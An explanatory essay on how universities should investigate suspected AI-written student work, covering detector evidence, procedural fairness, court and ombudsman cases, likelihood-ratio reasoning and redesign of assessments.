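The lecturer should first check what the assignment allowed. A high score may reflect AI use the student had declared, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). If the instructions let students use AI to improve their prose, a flag on polished prose is not evidence of misconduct.

After a detector flags an essay, somebody has to read it. Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin, which sells a detector, argues in *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* that heavy AI use is still a minority behaviour and that universities should adjust instead of panicking. The article proposes a policy in three stages. The teacher first reads the flagged work and compares it with the student's usual style, then talks to the student if the suspicion remains, and the student gets a genuine appeal if they sincerely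 deny wrongdoing. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't say how the case should be decided. If a student denies using AI, someone other than the accusing teacher should look at the evidence without the student having to appeal.

If the case becomes formal, the student needs to know exactly what they are accused of. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, gives the most detailed advice on this. According to its *Casework note*, the university should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and share all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, in time for the student to prepare. The OIA considers it good practice to work out whether the suspicion covers all or part of the essay. A student accused of generating an entire essay needs different evidence from one accused of having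 AI translate two paragraphs.

Opening a case can do harm even if the university later drops it. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this was part of why she missed out on a graduate job. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* quotes education consultant Lucie Vágnerová, who says many accused students lose sleep or seek counselling, including those who say they are innocent. A quick informal conversation avoids most of this harm, which is a good reason to have one before filing a report.

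### Recognising AI text by eye

Ordinary markers can miss most AI-written work, even though lecturers often say they can recognise it. When researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated work to their own university's assessments, it went undetected 94% of the time, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*. That figure describes the whole system, including markers who may not have been looking for AI, so it doesn't show how well they would do if asked directly.

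Training markers to spot AI answers can make their suspicions weaker evidence. Mellor (2026), in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*, reports an Open University study in which trained markers spotted more AI answers but also wrongly suspected more human ones. Suppose training raises the share of AI answers a marker suspects from 50% to 70%, and the share of human answers from 10% to 20%. The marker catches more cheating, but the likelihood ratio of a suspicion falls from 5 to 3.5.

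People who often use AI for writing may be much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. People who rarely used AI did little better than guessing. However, the study used published articles and their AI counterparts rather than first-year essays, and a misconduct case seldom has five expert readers.

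A panel has little basis for giving weight to a lecturer's general impression of the prose until the lecturer has taken a test on essays of known authorship. It can give more weight to specific observations, such as Micah Oelze's point that Orion Newby's essay at Adelphi cited works Oelze had not assigned, because other people can check them and the student can answer them.

### Drafts, sources and earlier work

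The OIA advises universities to ask students explicitly for notes and drafts, but universities sometimes fail to do so. *AI and academic misconduct*, a series of six case summaries the OIA published in July 2025, describes a university whose procedures said that it would ask to see notes, plans and earlier versions. The university didn't consider any, and the OIA told it to reconsider.

The version history of a document shows when each passage appeared and how it changed. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, describes a student whose argument collapses in the fourth draft and must be rebuilt, and claims that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake such a record. Goldbach sells software that documents the writing process. The claim is too strong, because a student can retype an AI essay over several evenings or ask the AI for a rougher version to present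 as a first draft. Still, faking a convincing history takes more effort and leaves the student with more to explain. Drafts are stronger evidence if they match something outside the student's control, such as a tutor's dated comments.

An honest student's file may also have a suspicious-looking edit history. Someone who writes in one program and pastes the result into another will appear to have produced 2,000 words in a second. The OIA therefore recommends telling students what the university thinks the file's metadata shows and letting them respond.

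Universities should also limit what they ask students to provide. Staff at Australian Catholic University asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has abandoned. One paramedic student told Bergin that students complied because they feared having to repeat a unit.

Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work can help if the student knows which pieces the panel is using. In the first of the OIA's cases, the panel compared an autistic student's essay with other work but did not share everything it relied on, so the student could not explain the differences. The student also pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work, so the second flag should have counted for less. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

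References are easier to check than style. In another case, a university treated references that appeared to be invented as a strong indication of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced earlier drafts, along with the sources they said they had actually used. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this unconvincing, and the university offered to reconsider. A panel can check each reference in turn. People often get the year of a real article wrong, but a plausible title attributed to a real scholar who never wrote it is much harder to explain. A university could also make submitting invented references an offence in itself, so that it would not have to prove where they came from.

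GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) describes a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan in which a student alleges that her instructor gave her outline to an AI model and treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof. Two essays written from the same outline will probably resemble each other whoever wrote them, so this comparison doesn't prove that the student used AI.

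### A conversation about the essay

A student who wrote an essay can usually explain it. *94 procent van de studenten gebruikt AI*, from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports research by England's higher education regulator in which students described classmates who could not recall basic details of work they had just handed in. A conversation with the student in the first week can therefore help show whether they wrote the work.

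Questioning a student about their work becomes less revealing as time passes. Suppose that 80% of students who used AI give poor answers whenever the university asks. If 20% of honest students do so after a week, a poor answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. If half of honest students do so after four months because they have forgotten the details, the ratio drops to 1.6. In one OIA case, an international student complained that the viva (an oral examination) had taken place long after submission. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand, and the questions covered the subject but gave the student no chance to describe how they had worked. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied on the viva alone.

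Someone should keep an accurate record of the viva. Another panel believed that a student had admitted there to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the full transcript, which the panel had, showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms. Perhaps the Turnitin score had already convinced the panel's members and they mistook an innocent answer for a confession, but the summary doesn't establish that.

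A conversation also tests confidence and fluency, so it can disadvantage students who are anxious or working in a second language. The autistic student in the first case could not attend a panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, and answered in writing. Written answers seem a fair alternative, provided the panel engages with them.

Sometimes the student admits using AI. One told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, after declaring no AI use on the submission form. The university considered the student's notes and written and spoken responses before giving a mark of zero, and the OIA found this reasonable. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty. The penalty may have been right, especially as the student had been through a misconduct process before, but a university that never gives such credit encourages students to deny misconduct.

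### Adding up the evidence in one case

For each of the 990 flagged essays in the running example, the flag alone gives odds of 10 to 1 that AI wrote it. One student then produces three weeks of drafts in which the argument gradually takes shape. If such drafts are ten times as likely to come from an honest writer as from someone who used AI, the odds fall to even. The university has to show that misconduct is more likely than not, and even odds do not meet that standard, so the panel should clear the student.

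More evidence can move the odds again.

| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Odds that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | – | 10 to 1 |
| Convincing drafts | 1/10 | 1 to 1 |
| A good explanation of the argument | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| One cited book does not exist | 6 | 2 to 1 |

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, which is enough for a finding on the balance of probabilities but far short of the stricter 20-to-1 standard. If the student then shows that the missing book is a real one with a garbled title, the citation becomes much weaker evidence of misconduct and the odds return to about 1 to 3.

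Every ratio after the first row is a guess. Nobody has measured how often students who use AI can produce convincing drafts. If the drafts were only three times as likely to come from an honest writer, the odds of AI use after seeing them would be 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. If they were 30 times as likely, the odds would be 1 to 3, or 25%. The initial odds of 10 to 1 also depend on the base rate. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the odds after seeing the drafts would be about 1 to 5.

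Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information. A student who studied an AI-written essay closely enough to forge drafts could probably explain it well too, so the drafts and the explanation provide some of the same information.

Missing drafts are harder to interpret. Suppose that 80% of honest students could supply convincing drafts and 8% of those who used AI could fake them. Convincing drafts would favour the student by 10:1, and their absence would multiply the odds of AI authorship by 4.6 (0.92 ÷ 0.20), raising them from 10:1 to 46:1 for our student. If the shares were 50% and 5%, drafts would still favour the student by 10:1, but their absence would multiply the odds by only 1.9. A university that has never told students to keep drafts should assume that many honest ones have none. Otherwise it comes close to making the student disprove the accusation,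 which the OIA says students do not have to do.

A panel should therefore not announce a calculated probability of guilt. The calculation is useful for finding which assumption the verdict depends on. If the panel would convict only by treating the drafts as weak evidence, it should explain in its decision why they are weak.

### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

A lecturer who suspects a student of misconduct is a witness and should not also judge the case. Australian Catholic University had a sound rule on paper. Its *Student Academic Misconduct Procedures* say that anyone who took part in the referral or investigation must not sit on the three-member faculty committee. The OIA adds that decision-makers should give clear reasons for the finding and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

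Adelphi University had no such separation. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and step in only if a university acted arbitrarily or did not substantially follow its own rules. Marber concluded that both were true of Adelphi in Newby's case.

The finding rested on Oelze's report. The day after it, Oelze emailed Newby that the integrity office's system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and had not used AI. Marber held that this email at the very least undermined the accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". That is a generous reading of the email, because in the passages quoted in the ruling Oelze criticises the procedure but does not withdraw his opinion of the essay.

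Marber's other grounds are firmer. Adelphi's code of conduct entitled students to an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. The university replied that only its separate code of academic integrity applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism cases. The conduct code also required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on the preponderance of the relevant information, meaning guilt must be more likely than not. Michael Lacombe, the integrity officer, did not meet these requirements because he ignored the results from the other two detectors. Those results were weak evidence, but he had to consider them before dismissing them. He also handled the appeal against his own finding, which in Marber's view made the right to appeal meaningless.

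The court ordered Adelphi to cancel the sanction and remove the violation from Newby's record. It did not rule on the accuracy of Turnitin or any other detector, and its judgment gives no error rate for any of the three. Another university could rely on the same score and win if it kept its own promises.

Oelze accused Newby of using Grammarly to generate the essay. According to Oelze's report, Newby said that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not written the work. The judgment records no attempt to find out whether he had used Grammarly's generative features or only its grammar checker, although that might have settled the matter.

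### Cases that schools won

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for allegedly using AI in an exam. According to the law firm Steptoe, a federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal. GradPilot, which sells essay help, reports that a state appeal court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Steptoe contrasts the case with Newby's because the professor relied on Yang's earlier writing style and on ideas the class had not covered, but GradPilot disagrees about the evidence and says the detector GPTZero was also involved.

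In *Harris v. Hingham*, the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student sued after he received a detention and a low grade over AI use in a history project. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to raise the grade or remove the detention, finding that the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke the rules. The ruling was preliminary, and GradPilot could not confirm how the case ended.

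GradPilot counts one win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases among the American lawsuits it tracks, and says no court has yet ruled a detector unlawful. The pending Yale case may come closest to testing whether using one is lawful. Thierry Rignol, a French student on an executive business course, alleges bias based on national origin after GPTZero flagged his final exam and Yale suspended him. The judge denied him a preliminary injunction in May 2025.

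Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the decided ones fit how courts normally treat university discipline. Courts check whether the procedure was fair and the conclusion reasonable, rather than investigating who wrote the essay. They can therefore uphold a penalty against an innocent student who had a fair hearing, or overturn one against a guilty student because the university skipped a step.

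### Six thousand referrals in one year

Australian Catholic University gave its staff good advice from the beginning. In a May 2023 notice, *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, it told them that the detector did not by itself indicate misconduct and that someone should review the submission further.

In 2024 the university recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin saw. A deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin score was the only evidence. If both the total and the quarter are right, the university dropped roughly 1,500 referrals after investigating them. We can't tell from this how many students were innocent,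 because some of those cleared may have used AI and some of those found responsible may not have.

Bergin's documents also suggest that the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. When the paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Broadley's account could still be true of the final decisions, but cases that took months were not dismissed immediately. The university told one student that ten weeks was within the permitted time, citing the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. Broadley acknowledged the delays and expressed regret.

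The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. According to the internal documents, it had known about problems with the tool for more than a year.

### Should universities stop using detectors?

This history is the best argument for a ban. Australian Catholic University warned its staff about the score and kept investigators off its committees, yet students still had to defend themselves against a percentage. Removing the score will stop busy people from treating it as proof, even if careful rules do not. A student can dispute an invented reference or a witness's memory, but can do little to challenge an unexplained score. Commercial detectors also vary enormously in quality. GradPilot recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which advertised a detector as 98% accurate when its accuracy was about 53%. Indiana University's business school no longer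 approves the use of any detector, according to Goldbach.

A ban would not end false accusations. The accusation in the Michigan case came from an instructor's own judgement, and the case involves no named detector. Lecturers without software would still suspect students from reading their work, and most have never tested how often they are right. They might also suspect some groups of students more than others, with no record that anyone could audit.

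Many organisations take a middle position, in which a flag may start an inquiry but cannot decide it. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. NCLT, an English school trust, gives similar advice in *Assessment Malpractice Artificial Intelligence Secondary Schools* (2026), which lists detectors alongside comparison with earlier work and suggests a discussion with the student. The main argument for this position is that a conversation harms an honest student far less than a penalty does, and that a flag that multiplies the odds by 90 is a much better way to choose whom to talk to than a hunch.

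With this approach, the score can still bias whoever judges the rest of the evidence. To address this, a university could have one officer share the detector's report with the student and collect the evidence, while a panel decides the case from a file that omits the score. The student could ask the officer to show the panel the report. Cases with no evidence besides the score would fail, and some students who cheated carefully would go unpunished.

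Supporters of the third position would give a strong detector's result real weight. In the admissions data from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged at most 0.3% of essays. With that false positive rate and a sensitivity of 90%, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 300. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a flagged student used AI would then be 33 to 1, which exceeds even the demanding 20-to-1 standard. Panels accept much weaker testimony, so it seems inconsistent to exclude the flag because it comes from a machine. With the convincing drafts from the earlier example, the odds would still be 3.3 to 1, and a panel that ignored the flag would clear someone who probably used AI.

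The argument is sound if its numbers apply to the student in question, but a rate measured on admissions essays may not. A university that had tested its detector on its own students' old essays, and gave accused students the results, could reasonably let a panel weigh a flag alongside other evidence. A university without such results should keep to the middle position.

The OIA has also considered a complaint from an MBA student that a detector had classed a marker's feedback as partly AI-generated. The university replied that such tools were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the university could give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked. Universities that treat flags on staff writing this way should do the same for students who can show how they wrote an essay.

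### What undetected cheating costs

Caution in acting on a detector's flag also harms honest students when it lets cheating go unpunished. Ian Bauckham, England's chief regulator of qualifications, argues in *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating* that AI-generated coursework is unfair to students who do their own and makes grades meaningless. One student in the English regulator's research found it very discouraging to write an essay alone and get the same mark as someone who had let AI do the work. Goldbach adds that honest graduates lose the most if employers stop trusting degrees.

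An undetected AI essay slightly reduces the value of everyone's degree, and it can do more direct harm where students compete for a prize or a funded place. A wrongful finding does serious harm to one person. Honest students are exposed to both harms, so lowering the standard of proof to protect them may not help them. It would also do nothing about AI-written essays that nobody flags.

### Changing the assessment

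If a university cannot reliably establish who wrote take-home essays, it can set fewer of them. Regulators are moving in this direction. *Making AI work for students*, published on 11 November 2026, is joint research by the regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE, and draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions, mostly in England. It concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work is meant to test, and that detectors do not identify AI use consistently. Universities usually cannot prove conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. The regulator expects secure assessments, designed to prevent AI use, to be the most effective option in many cases.

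Conversations are decent evidence of how universities are coping, though they cannot measure how common cheating is. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, McVitty (2026), who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, found the conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more help with how to make the changes, since many universities lack the money to do it properly. The think tank Policy Exchange had gone further in August. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) says the think tank found that four-fifths of institutions relied on assessments that could be "highly vulnerable" to cheating and called for an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams.

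Schools in New South Wales may set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's final school qualification, starting with students who finish in 2027. The NSW Department of Education announced the limit on 1 September in *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026). The task can count for at most 15% of the school-based marks. Those marks make up half of the final result, so the task is worth no more than 7.5% of the total, according to Information Age's *NSW restricts take home assessments over AI fears*. The state's standards authority, NESA, also tells schools in *Use of AI by students for the HSC* that if they use a detector at all, they should treat it as only one input to a teacher's review and never as the sole proof.

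This greatly reduces what a student can gain by cheating at home, and what an honest student can lose through a false flag on that task. It also reduces the reward for an important skill, because a timed exam cannot test whether someone can research a question for six weeks and rebuild an argument that fails. Oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably, as Goldbach points out. According to the English research, both kinds of exam take a lot of time and money.

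The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two "lanes", a model the University of Bath adopted in September 2026. In the secure lane, supervision prevents AI use. In the open lane, students may use AI and lecturers design the task accordingly. Neither lane needs a detector. The difficult cases come from take-home assignments that fit neither lane because they allow AI for some purposes but not others, and nobody can check how students used it.

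Some assignments will probably stay in between. New South Wales exempted courses built around a major work, such as creative arts and its most advanced English course, because students develop those projects over a long period. For such work, a university could ask every student for dated drafts and a short discussion as part of the mark. The evidence would then exist before anyone came under suspicion, so a student would not have to reconstruct months of writing after a detector flagged it.
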